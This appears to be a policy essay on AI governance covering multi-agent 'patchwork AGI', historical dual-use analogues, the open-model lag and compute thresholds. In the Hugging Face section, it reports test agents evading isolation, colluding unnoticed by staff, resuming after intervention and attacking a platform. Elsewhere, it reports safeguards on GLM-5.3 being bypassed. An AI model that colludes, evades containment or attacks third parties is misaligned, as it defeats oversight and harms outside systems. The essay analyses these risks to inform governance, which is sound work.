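Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring the network of agents as well as testing each agent. An observer could draw each agent as a point and each exchange as a line, then look for clusters that stay together and communicate heavily. Such a cluster might be the core of a new collective capability. Other signs would be that the best groups can complete harder tasks than before, or that new partnerships keep producing new kinds of ability.

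None of this is conclusive, because a busy cluster might be accounting agents exchanging invoices. On MoltBook, popular posts drew up to about ten different repliers, but the discussions averaged only about one and a half levels of replies, so the number of contacts is a poor measure of cooperation. An observer would need to know what the agents were exchanging and whether it helped them, which is hard to learn when many owners hold the records.

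A group can also be capable without a common goal. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) distinguishes collective intelligence, which concerns solving problems, from collective agency, which concerns whether the group acts as a single agent. A network whose members all pursue different aims could still give one malicious user a dangerous ability, so it would be a mistake to wait for signs of a common goal.

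There may be no clear moment when a patchwork AGI arrives, because a network constantly gains and loses members and its skills may accumulate one partnership at a time. It is also a matter of judgment how broad its abilities must be to count as general. People may blur the line further by doing jobs the agents cannot do, such as physical work. Tomašev and colleagues would still count such a network as a weaker form of patchwork AGI if the agents set the objectives and people only carried out narrow tasks. For these reasons, they recommend tracking trends as well as setting thresholds. A new orchestrator could still cause a sudden jump in ability, but it might go unnoticed until someone gave the network a task that required the new ability.

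### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from each other had begun to cooperate, and that about 700 joined the attack. It judged that the group reached milestones its members likely could not have reached alone.

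The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reports that OpenAI's agents had been helping each other with tests since May, unnoticed by staff, and caused an internal outage on July 4. OpenAI intervened, but within days the agents were cooperating again. Drexler had argued that collusion between superintelligent question-answering systems is fragile and easy to disrupt under conditions chosen to discourage it. The behavior of OpenAI's agents suggests how much those conditions matter.

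One reading is that the agents had a new collective capability. Even identical agents can gain a lot by sharing what they discover. Suppose a task has three steps, and each agent has a 1% chance of finding the way past each one. An agent working alone has a one-in-a-million chance of completing all three. If 700 agents work separately, the chance that any of them finishes is about 0.07%. If they share every success, the group needs only one agent to solve each step, and its chance of finishing is about 99.7%. Real agents would do worse, because copies of a model tend to fail in the same places. But the calculation shows how a group could do something practically impossible for any member alone, without any of them becoming more skilled. Sharing may also explain why these 1,200 agents achieved more together than the two million on MoltBook, who had no common task and seldom replied to each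 other.

The investigators' judgment fits this explanation, but it is not experimental evidence. Nobody has published a comparison in which the same number of agents attempted the same tasks in true isolation. The investigators had six days at OpenAI to examine more than 70,000 messages and files, along with 1,300 transcripts. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), they relied heavily on AI agents to do so, including one that had taken part in the attack. They did not think that agent had deceived them, but could not confirm this.

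The other reading is that ordinary security failed. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart, and if it had succeeded, there would have been no group. Kahn (2026) concluded in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* that all companies should rethink how they secure AI agents. OpenAI responded with tighter security, more monitoring of its internal agents and slower research. Cotra, one of the investigators, told Axios that concentrating only on secure test environments is a "losing battle", because agents with the same motivations will be much more capable in six months.

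Both readings can be true, since the security failure allowed the group to form and its collective capability determined how far it got. Better isolation would prevent such groups from forming in a developer's own tests, but would do little about someone who connects hundreds of agents on purpose. OpenAI's Michael Dalton warned at a security conference in August that attackers would soon do that.

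The incident is weaker evidence for the patchwork hypothesis. It arose inside OpenAI, a frontier developer, among agents running on the company's own models, rather than in an open network of specialists with different owners. OpenAI could intervene, give investigators access to the records and answer for what happened, and California has since sued it over the attack. If the 700 agents had belonged to 700 owners, investigators would have had to find those owners before reading any transcripts.

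## Unplanned dangerous capabilities in other technologies

Governments have already had to deal with dangerous capabilities that nobody planned, or that someone built from parts sold for other purposes. The mousepox experiment published in 2001 resembles a by-product capability because research into pest control produced an unexpectedly lethal virus. Armed consumer drones are assembled capabilities. The drug-discovery model that returned toxic molecules is harder to classify because its makers deliberately reversed its purpose but had never thought of it as dangerous before. The atomic bomb differs from these cases because a government set out to build it.

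### Mousepox

Ron Jackson and Ian Ramshaw were looking for a way to control mice in Australia. They genetically modified the mousepox virus, hoping to make the animals infertile. The modified virus killed them instead, including mice vaccinated against ordinary mousepox. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so the result raised the fear that someone could alter smallpox to defeat the vaccine.

The researchers' proposal mentioned the possibility of a lethal virus but called it unlikely because earlier test mice had been genetically resistant, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*. A biosafety committee at CSIRO (Australia's national science agency) and a government committee on genetic modification reviewed the proposal. By Jackson's account, neither raised anything beyond routine containment. Jackson also recalled that four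 earlier papers had reported a similar effect in a related virus. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) reports that another group at the same institution thought the result predictable and the experiment a mistake. So the information needed for a better forecast probably existed, but the reviewers didn't use it.

After the mice died, the researchers could destroy the virus, but they would still know how to make it, and they had to decide whether to publish. They consulted colleagues, including two eminent smallpox experts, who saw no reason to suppress the work. The Australian government did not object either, because the research had not violated the treaty against biological weapons. Lewis and colleagues add that officials worried another group might make the same change without realizing the danger. The paper appeared in February 2001, and CSIRO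 later ended the project before completing it.

Policy developed slowly. In 2004 the US National Research Council introduced the phrase "dual use dilemma" for beneficial research that someone could misuse, as Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) recount in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*. The US government issued its first oversight policy on March 29, 2012, after a second controversy, over experiments that made H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals. That policy and its 2014 companion applied to fifteen pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experimental result, according to *Improved understanding of biorisk for research involving microbial modification*. Mousepox was not on the list, so the new policy would not have covered an American laboratory that repeated the mousepox experiment that had started the debate eleven years earlier.

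A 2017 framework added another review for research that might create or enhance pandemic pathogens. By early 2023 it had led to three reviews, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. The low number could mean that dangerous proposals are rare or that agencies failed to refer them, and outsiders have had little way to tell which. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, found in *High Risk Research* (2026) that the health department still did not consistently disclose how it weighed risks or how many such projects existed.

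On July 20, 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced all these policies. It drops the list of pathogens and classifies experiments by what they might produce. It bans federal funding for work with a substantial risk of making a biological agent more dangerous in specified ways, if the consequences for society could be serious. Less clear-cut proposals go to an independent review body. If researchers find that work already under way may meet the definition, they must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours.

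This last rule suits unplanned capabilities best, and it might well have caught the mousepox result. The screening of proposals might have missed it, because that review depends on someone expecting the danger. It leaves out results that experts would consider "technically possible, but highly unlikely", and the mousepox proposal had described its lethal outcome in much the same way.

The policy also does not cover most privately funded work. Institutions that receive federal money must report dangerous research they conduct with other funds, but the government only encourages other institutions to adopt similar oversight. This is a large gap because government pays for less than half of US life-science research, according to *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity*, which cites a company that funded the construction of horsepox, another relative of smallpox. The American Society for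 Microbiology, by contrast, warned that shutting down such broadly defined categories of research would hinder the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review bodies, so there is no evidence yet about how well the policy works.

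### A drug-discovery model

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, had built software that proposes new drug molecules and avoids ones it predicts will be toxic. A Swiss government laboratory invited the company to speak at a conference on how such technology could be misused, a question its researchers had never considered. As an experiment, they made the software favor toxic molecules instead. In under six hours, it produced the 40,000 or so candidates mentioned earlier. These included known chemical weapons, none of which were in the software's training data.

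The researchers did not make any of the molecules or check whether anyone could, and the toxicity of the new ones is only a prediction. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that designing candidates has become easy, but much weaker evidence that this would lead to a weapon. The work also required people who understood the software and knew what the results meant.

One team built the system by combining parts that already existed for ordinary drug research. The company said it would restrict its own product, but noted that similar software was freely available. Making a dangerous substance still takes materials, equipment and skill, so production offers better opportunities for control than software does. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies to production and bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, including those not yet conceived. This breadth is useful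 because software can propose thousands of new molecules overnight.

Four years after the experiment became public, there are hardly any rules for the design stage. The 2026 US policy exempts purely computational research from its ban unless a foreign country, institution or person of concern takes part, although the policy does apply when someone proposes to create a biological agent designed on a computer. Its definitions cover organisms and toxins of biological origin, so it would not cover a wholly synthetic poison even without the exemption. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that instead of a prohibition, the government chose to have a group of officials from several agencies monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

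### Consumer drones

In 2011 the technology scholar John Villasenor predicted that armed drones guided by video would eventually be available to almost anyone who badly wanted them. Within six years the Islamic State had proved him right, using equipment made for hobbyists and photographers.

Islamic State operatives bought ordinary quadcopters and components and modified them, in some cases to drop small bombs. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Islamic State and Drones* (2018) reconstructs the network of companies that supplied the group. Some companies placed the orders, and others in a different country shipped the goods, typically to Turkish towns near the Syrian border. VICE's *How the Islamic State Gets Its Drones* explains that the orders looked like hobbyists' purchases. No seller could see the whole program from its own sale of a legal product.

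The group also tried to make its own aircraft. In February 2016, investigators from Conflict Armament Research, a British organization that traces weapons, found an abandoned workshop in the Iraqi city of Ramadi. The Independent reports that it contained wings, fuselages and evidence of attempts to build much larger drones from scratch. But the drones the group bought did more damage. In October 2016, a small one exploded after Kurdish forces had shot it down, killing two fighters, according to Gizmodo's *ISIS Is Now Using Hobby Drones to Kill People*. During 2017, the Islamic State published images or video of more than 200 drone attacks, which a researcher collected for The New Arab's *Killer toys* (2018). The group chose what to publish, so the collection is a record of its propaganda as well as its attacks.

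The threat peaked in the spring of 2017 and then declined along with the group's power. Drone rules contributed little to the decline. The United States had required owners to register all but the lightest drones since December 2015, but the rule was meant to identify careless pilots, and an armed group in Syria was not expected to comply. Investigators did trace some recovered drones back to their purchase, which helps to close down a supply network, but only after the drones have reached the battlefield.

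The manufacturer had more direct control. In 2017 DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market, used its software to disable its drones in parts of Iraq and Syria. This worked only on unmodified drones and depended on the company being willing to inconvenience legitimate users. DJI suspended sales to Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, and China introduced broader export controls on drones in September 2023. Both armies still obtained and armed large numbers of consumer drones, because it is very hard to keep a product sold to millions of people away from a determined buyer.

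### The atomic bomb

The atomic bomb grew out of an accidental discovery. In December 1938, German chemists studying uranium unexpectedly found that its atoms could split. Physicists quickly saw the military implications, and in 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt about them. Building the bomb took a deliberate program that employed more than 100,000 people, most of them at huge plants for producing enriched uranium and plutonium.

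The United States later tested how much of the difficulty of building a nuclear bomb lay in the design. In the Nth Country Experiment, which began in spring 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists to design a bomb from public information. They produced a "credible" design in three years, according to the National Security Archive's *Nuclear Proliferation and the Nth Country Experiment* (2025). The Nuclear Museum cautions that the reports are too heavily censored for outsiders to confirm that the design would have worked. If the laboratory judged the design correctly, access to plutonium or enriched uranium was a much greater obstacle than the design, which is how Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* interprets the result.

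Governments built their controls around nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. States without nuclear weapons that join the treaty must let the agency's inspectors check that nobody diverts material from power stations or laboratories to weapons. Inspectors compare a country's records with what they measure on site, which is possible because the material is physical, rare and difficult to replace.

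In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 to 20 nuclear powers in the 1970s, according to Amusing Planet's *The 1967 Experiment That Proved Anyone Can Design a Nuclear Weapon* (2023). There are nine today. South Africa also built a few bombs, then dismantled them. Kennedy's warning is a poor baseline for judging the safeguards, even though the comparison makes them look very successful. Many countries also went without nuclear weapons because bombs are expensive, because an ally promised to defend them, or because they didn't want any.

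Safeguards have failed too. India deliberately used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes in its 1974 nuclear test. Inspectors missed much of Iraq's secret program until after the 1991 Gulf War, a failure that led to stronger inspection powers in 1997. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Still, each of these efforts took years and required a state.

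### Where control was possible

| Case | Scarce input | Who could do it | Visible use | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mousepox | None beyond a virus, a laboratory and skill | Many laboratories | Only when the researchers published | 11 years to the first US policy, with no known misuse |
| Drug-discovery model | None for the design stage | Many software teams | Almost none | Under six hours for the search |
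| Consumer drones | None | Any organized group with money | Obvious, but only after attacks began | About six months from early killings to the peak |
| Atomic bomb | Plutonium or enriched uranium | A small number of states | Large plants and test explosions | 25 years from first use to the treaty |

A scarce input seems to matter most, partly because it brings the other advantages with it. Uranium enrichment takes large plants that are hard to hide and that few countries can afford. Building them also takes long enough for diplomats to react. The Nth Country Experiment strengthens this view because it removed one rival explanation, that the bomb was too difficult to design.

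Having few drone makers helped less than one might expect. DJI supplied much of the market, but thousands of people could turn its drones into weapons. A few organizations may therefore make a component that a great many people can combine with other parts. DJI kept some influence only because its drones still depended on its software after the sale, much as a developer keeps control of a model that runs on its own servers. Developers have little such control over an open-weight model, which is more like a drone whose owner has removed the software lock.

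A slow response matters only if the capability spreads before rules are in place. The United States took 11 years to respond to mousepox, and nobody is known to have exploited the delay. But even a one-year delay in responding to the Islamic State's drones would have meant that rules came after the worst of the attacks.

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, similarly suggests that nuclear-style international governance may suit AI that could cause broad harm, takes substantial resources and depends on physical assets that others can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but widely accessible, he considers genetic engineering the better model. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips, so it would be closer to building a nuclear weapon, while an attack system built from open models would be closer to the mousepox experiment. The genetic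 engineering model is less encouraging, because American rules for biology took a long time to arrive and it is hard to tell what effect they have had.

### How much four cases can prove

All four cases are famous because something dramatic happened. Modified viruses that turned out to be harmless rarely get written about, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often research produces a dangerous surprise. Some dangerous results may also be missing from the record. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of researchers who threw out their virus stocks after an alarming result and never published it. If those stories are true, dangerous surprises are more common than the published record suggests.

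Some less famous cases show that a danger can be overestimated and that restrictions have drawbacks. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralize, and they withheld its genetic sequence as a precaution. Other laboratories later examined the organism and contradicted that claim. Lewis and colleagues point out that the secrecy had limited the number of groups that could check the danger or work on a treatment. OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 were a similar false alarm. A history of only disasters and near misses would omit these drawbacks and make every restriction look wise.

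A single case can still refute a general rule, however the case was chosen. Mousepox shows that a risk can remain uncontrolled after researchers have written it down and two committees have read it. The drones show that a correct prediction does not always lead to preparation. How the cases were chosen matters a great deal, however, for estimating how well a policy works, and the evidence on that is thin for all four.

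The nuclear comparison is particularly popular. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that use it and argues that such analogies can inform policy even where the technologies differ greatly. Käte Hamburger Kolleg's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* warns against treating history as a blueprint, since states adopted the nuclear controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. The scarcity of nuclear material made inspections possible, but governments still had to consent to them.

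A more serious objection is that software is easier to copy than anything in these cases. Anyone can duplicate a file of model weights at almost no cost, and no inspector can count the copies. The closest precedent may be encryption. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption software as if it were a weapon, but the program PGP spread around the world after its release in 1991, and the government dropped most of the commercial restrictions in 2000. Vermeer advises caution about using encryption as a model for governing AI that is both accessible and very risky.

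But information spread easily in the older cases too. Any library could hold the mousepox paper, and the Livermore physicists needed only public sources. A later step, which required materials, equipment or practical skill, held back the harm. Lewis and colleagues make this point by contrasting nuclear weapons, which only a large state could build even with perfect knowledge, with a flaw in banking software, which one person could exploit. The objection is therefore much stronger for some AI capabilities than for others. A model that breaks into computers can carry out the whole attack in software, whereas someone who uses a model to help design a pathogen must still do laboratory work, and the controls on that work remain useful.

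For those attacks, the closest equivalent to a scarce material may be the ability to perform the hardest step. Lewis and colleagues argue that when a dangerous project needs several pieces of information, the piece that is hardest to discover is the most hazardous to release. In the mid-2026 tests of hacking ability, small open models could often recognize a flaw, but turning it into a working attack usually took a frontier model. Withholding that model keeps the ability from spreading until open models catch up, which would take months at the recent pace. Defenders can copy their repairs as easily as attackers copy their tools, but the repairs help only if the owners of vulnerable systems install them in that time.

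## Whether frontier programs or integrators would reach transformative AI first

The number of months open models take to catch up matters for transformative AI as well as for hacking. If the delay is short and integrators are good at improving the models they download, one of them might build a transformative system before any frontier developer does.

The word "first" is ambiguous because transformative AI is defined by its effect on society, and a model has little effect until it is used. A developer could be the first to have a capable enough system, while thousands of integrators bring about the transition by putting it to work. Governments would want to know about the system well before the transition, so the more useful question is who would have such a system first.

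### Scale, scaffolds and unreleased models

General ability has mostly increased with scale, as it did from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the later example of GPT-4, probably the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which showed new abilities in mathematics and coding. They expect the organizations that spend most on training to keep encountering new abilities first, though they allow for exceptions. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, needed only about 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of what GPT-3 used, and similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. But such a narrow tool seems more likely to be dangerous than to transform a whole economy.

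Frontier developers also do much of the integrator's work themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI sell their own coding agents, and *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from users. A developer can fix through training the weaknesses in its model that an outside integrator has to work around.

Outsiders also see the developers' best work late. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. Her account rests on more than two dozen unnamed sources, and employees worried about safety may be the most willing to talk to a reporter. But published results support the claim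 about capability. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem is even more relevant because it shows a frontier developer acting as an integrator on a very large scale. The problem is whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that they can, by developing a singularity in finite time. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the company used roughly 10,000 agents and an internal model that was "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra".

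The programmer and blogger Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's description of the work. On September 1, 2026, the company heard rumors that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved and set its agents to work on all the open ones. They reached the Navier–Stokes result about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The agents had exchanged 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens. If all 10,000 agents worked on this problem, each averaged about 270 messages and 13 million tokens.

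One company owned the model, the computers and the records, so the result differs from the patchwork hypothesis, though it resembles it in having thousands of agents solve a problem together. Many other companies and most governments could afford the cost, which OpenAI put in the "millions of dollars", but they could not get the model. Running the same number of agents on GPT-6 Astra would show how much of the result came from using a better model. Until someone reports such a test, the result supports the frontier case mainly by showing that a developer can run a huge number of agents on its strongest model before anyone else has access to it.

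### What integrators have in their favor

Integrators can improve a model cheaply. The review by Davidson and colleagues found compute-equivalent gains that were often above 5. Integrators also far outnumber frontier developers, and they try different things. Pilz and colleagues expect that once an ability reaches individuals and small research groups, its range of uses may grow greatly, because they have broader interests than companies do.

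A lot of useful knowledge is also outside the frontier companies. A hospital knows why patients miss appointments, and a factory knows which faults its machines develop, but neither publishes much of this. A developer can buy some of it or find partners who have it, but can't easily do so in every industry at once. The developer also needs customers who will adapt its models to their work, because their spending pays for the next model.

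Businesses also have good reasons to choose cheaper systems. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), the head of the software company Kong says use of open-weight models is surging because flagship models are "too expensive". Mozilla's technology chief says a cheaper model works well enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. One investor expects open models to eventually handle 95% of business queries.

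That forecast favors integrators if transformative AI turns out to be a very large number of ordinary systems doing ordinary work. It favors them less if the transformation depends on problems that only the best models can solve, because most of those problems could fall within the other 5%. Demand for cheap specialists is therefore better evidence of who will spread AI through the economy than of who will first reach a new level of ability.

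Some researchers expect systems of agents to be a better path to general AI than a single ever-larger model. In *Position*, Liao, Li and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that such systems generalize better and use resources more efficiently. Even if they are right, integrators would not necessarily get there first, because frontier programs can build these systems too, as OpenAI did with its team of mathematicians' agents.

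An integrator that relies on a developer's servers depends on a powerful supplier that may become a competitor. The Navier–Stokes announcement led to a dispute over credit, which, according to Axios, raised the question of whether researchers can safely use frontier labs' tools for unpublished work. The developer can also withdraw access. Using open-weight models avoids both problems, but their capabilities lag behind the frontier.

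### Cheaper training helps both sides

The cost of training AI models to a given level of performance has fallen quickly, which may seem to favor outsiders. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

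Pilz and colleagues explain why the leaders gain too. They define compute efficiency as the performance a developer gets for each dollar spent on training compute. Cheaper chips and better algorithms improve it, which lowers the price of a given performance so that more people can afford it (the access effect) and raises the performance a given budget can buy (the performance effect).

Suppose it costs $100 million to train a model with a certain ability, and efficiency then improves tenfold. A company with $10 million can now train one, which is the access effect. But a company that still spends $100 million can train a model that would previously have cost $1 billion, so it stays ahead of the smaller company.

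The leader's advantage shrinks if performance hits a ceiling. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so spending more on that problem soon stopped being worthwhile, and everyone else could catch up. But in a direct contest, even a small lead can be valuable, as it is for a trader whose program reacts slightly faster than rivals' programs. A ceiling affects how long a lead lasts but does not by itself let a follower get there first.

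In this model, Pilz and colleagues make two simplifying assumptions. The first is that everyone's spending stays constant, which understates the leaders' advantage because the largest investors have historically increased their spending faster than others. The second is that people can use only the models they train themselves, which overstates that advantage because integrators use models trained by others. When a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone who downloads them gets its full ability at once, however little they could have spent on training. How far downloadable models lag behind the frontier therefore matters more to an integrator than the cost of training.

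### How far behind open models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures each open model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a combined index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China. Claude Fable 5.1 had matched its score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

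Earlier lags at release ranged from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 to 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, so Raschka's figures show no steady trend toward parity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the group's findings, gives similar average lags on its own index, about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open model in October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored about where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had tested the previous GLM model and a DeepSeek model and found them four to seven months behind, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The two papers' ranges overlap and come from different tests, so we can't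 tell from them whether the gap has widened again.

Public tests may overstate the ability of open models. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated comparison on 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on tests with private questions. This may be because developers tuned open models to the public tests, or because answers leaked into the training data. If so, an integrator working on a new problem would be using a model further behind the frontier than the public tests suggest.

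All these lags are between open models and closed models that developers had already released or announced. Raschka points out that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer.

### How much outsiders would have to add

A simple illustration shows how large an advantage in enhancements an integrator would need. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Suppose that at the frontier it grows by a factor *r* each year, and that open models lag by *L* years. If the frontier developer's best model has effective compute *F*, the best open model has *F*/*r*ᴸ. Outsiders' enhancements multiply this by *g*, and the developer's own enhancements multiply *F* by *h*. Outsiders are ahead only if

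*g* × *F*/*r*ᴸ > *h* × *F*, or *g*/*h* > *r*ᴸ.

With *r* = 10 and *L* = 0.5, the right-hand side is the square root of 10, or about 3.2. Outsiders whose enhancements gave a factor of five would pass a developer that added none. If the developer used the same enhancements, *g*/*h* would be 1, and the outsiders would still be six months behind.

The figures that Pilz and colleagues cite support the value of 10, though it was chosen for convenience. Compute for the largest training runs had doubled about every six months since 2010, a factor of 4 a year. Every nine months, better algorithms halved the compute needed to train an image classifier, a factor of about 2.5 a year. Multiplying the two factors gives about 10. These data end in 2022, and progress on image classifiers may differ from progress on language models.

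Growth may have slowed since. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. That figure measures new chips, not the largest training runs, but if training compute now grew at the same pace and algorithms kept improving as before, *r* would be about 6.3, and outsiders would need to be 2.5 times better at enhancement to make up a six-month lag.

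The table applies *r* = 10 to the published lags.

| Comparison | Lag | *g*/*h* must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| General index, Raschka | 93 days | 1.8 |
| Cybersecurity, AISI | 4 to 7 months | 2.2 to 3.8 |
| Cybersecurity, Barry | 6 to 7 months | 3.2 to 3.8 |
| Private tests, *How far behind are open models?* | 8 to 10 months | 4.6 to 6.8 |

None of these factors is large next to the compute-equivalent gains in the earlier review, so the integrators' case should not be dismissed. But *g* alone does not settle the question, because a frontier developer can copy a published technique, often within weeks, which pushes *g*/*h* back toward 1. Outsiders keep an advantage only if they have something the developer can't easily copy, such as private data, a laboratory or a secret technique, or if the developer isn't interested in the problem.

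Even if outsiders' advantage in enhancement is too small for them to win, it shortens their lag to *L* − log*ᵣ*(*g*/*h*) years. For example, when *r* is 10, outsiders who are twice as good at enhancement cut a six-month lag to about two and a half months.

The right value of *L* also depends on which model the integrator uses. An integrator who builds on a closed frontier model through the developer's service doesn't have to wait for open weights, so the relevant lag is only the time between the developer's first internal use of the model and its release. If that lag were three months, the factor would be 1.8. An integrator who needs open weights for a hacking system would wait those three months plus the six or seven that Barry reports, which would raise the factor to about 6.

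The formula leaves out a good deal:

- Compute-equivalent gains vary from task to task, so a single *g* cannot describe a general system.
- Published scores already include some prompting and scaffolding, and counting those gains again in *g* or *h* would exaggerate them.
- Developers have skilled staff and enough computing power to run thousands of agents, which few outsiders can match.
- Ability may jump, whereas the formula assumes that it grows smoothly with effective compute.
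- Thousands of integrators are at work, and the best of them could have a much higher *g* than the average.

The last omission favors outsiders, and the previous two mostly favor developers. On balance, a frontier developer looks more likely to have the first transformative system, because it starts ahead and can adopt most of what outsiders discover. This assumes that developers keep training stronger models, and Mills reports that some insiders want them to stop. If the leaders stopped and everyone else continued, open models would catch up after some months, and the better integrator would then reach transformative AI first.

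### Who would be second

The next model with hacking ability similar to Claude Mythos Preview's was GPT-5.5, from another frontier developer. It did nearly as well on ExploitGym and on one of the AI Security Institute's simulated networks. No integrator is known to have matched either model by combining weaker models.

Integrators gained the ability to carry out exploitation when a third developer, Z.ai, published a model that had it. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 had almost always failed at exploitation in the mid-2026 tests, but Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic on September 29, reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that its successor, GLM-5.3, was strong at building complete attacks on its own. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models. The finding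 that exploitation needed a closed frontier model stayed true for only a few months.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in presenting its rival's safeguards as lax, but other testing supports the claim about the model's ability. In a controlled test, Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions, at roughly $1,000 each. This was easier than starting from nothing because a fix points to the flaw it repairs, but that makes little difference to anyone who hasn't yet received the update.

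A longer lead over second place gives defenders more time to deal with software vulnerabilities, provided that the leader shares access to its AI with them. Fasano and colleagues report that organizations in Project Glasswing used early access to Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

### Who would be first to cause harm

The first organization to have a capability is also the first that can lose control of it. Mills reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face used unreleased models. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A developer may run thousands of copies of its strongest model for months before outsiders have anything comparable, so any accident with a model that capable during those months would involve the developer's own copies.

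Once the ability spreads, the number of actors who have it starts to matter more than their skill. In an invented example with independent risks, five developers have a dangerous ability for six months, and each has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in that time. The chance of at least one disaster is about 5%. Then 2,000 outsiders get the ability, and each has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in the following six months. The chance that at least one of them does is about 86%, or about 18% if defenders used the first six months to reduce each outsider's chance to 0.01%. Outsiders could therefore be the more likely source of the first disaster even if a developer always has the ability first and each outsider is less dangerous than a developer.

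Recent events don't show clearly which group is doing more damage. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026, known as "Black October", and treats it as when the cyber risks of AI began to materialize. But a disclosure can be good news, because it lets people repair the flaw. Lambert also mentions the suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, though he cautions that the cryptocurrency industry already had a long history of thefts. Neither event can be attributed to open or closed models without knowing what the attackers used.

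An attacker can also do harm without the newest capabilities if the system is good enough to defeat a weak target, as in the attacks the NCSC has observed. An integrator a year behind the frontier can therefore still be the first to attack a particular hospital.

The two routes also overlap, because many integrators, such as Sakana AI, build on frontier models. When an attacker uses a commercial model bought from an illegal reseller, the developer has supplied the capability, the reseller has removed the developer's control over who can use it, and the attacker, acting as an integrator, does the harm.

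## Rules triggered by computing power

An attacker who builds a hacking system around someone else's model may need only a few ordinary computers, but training a frontier model takes a data center. Lawmakers have mostly based their AI rules on that difference by setting a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer.

### Why compute became the handle

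Training compute roughly tracks a model's general ability, and a developer can't easily cut it without getting a weaker model. Two people can also calculate it and agree on the result. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, contrasts this with testing a model's abilities, where testers can choose between rival benchmarks and reach different conclusions. A developer can also train a model to do well or badly on a known test, and it is very hard to prove that a model lacks an ability.

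A developer can also estimate a model's compute before training starts, because it has to reserve the chips in advance, while testers have to wait until there is a model to test.

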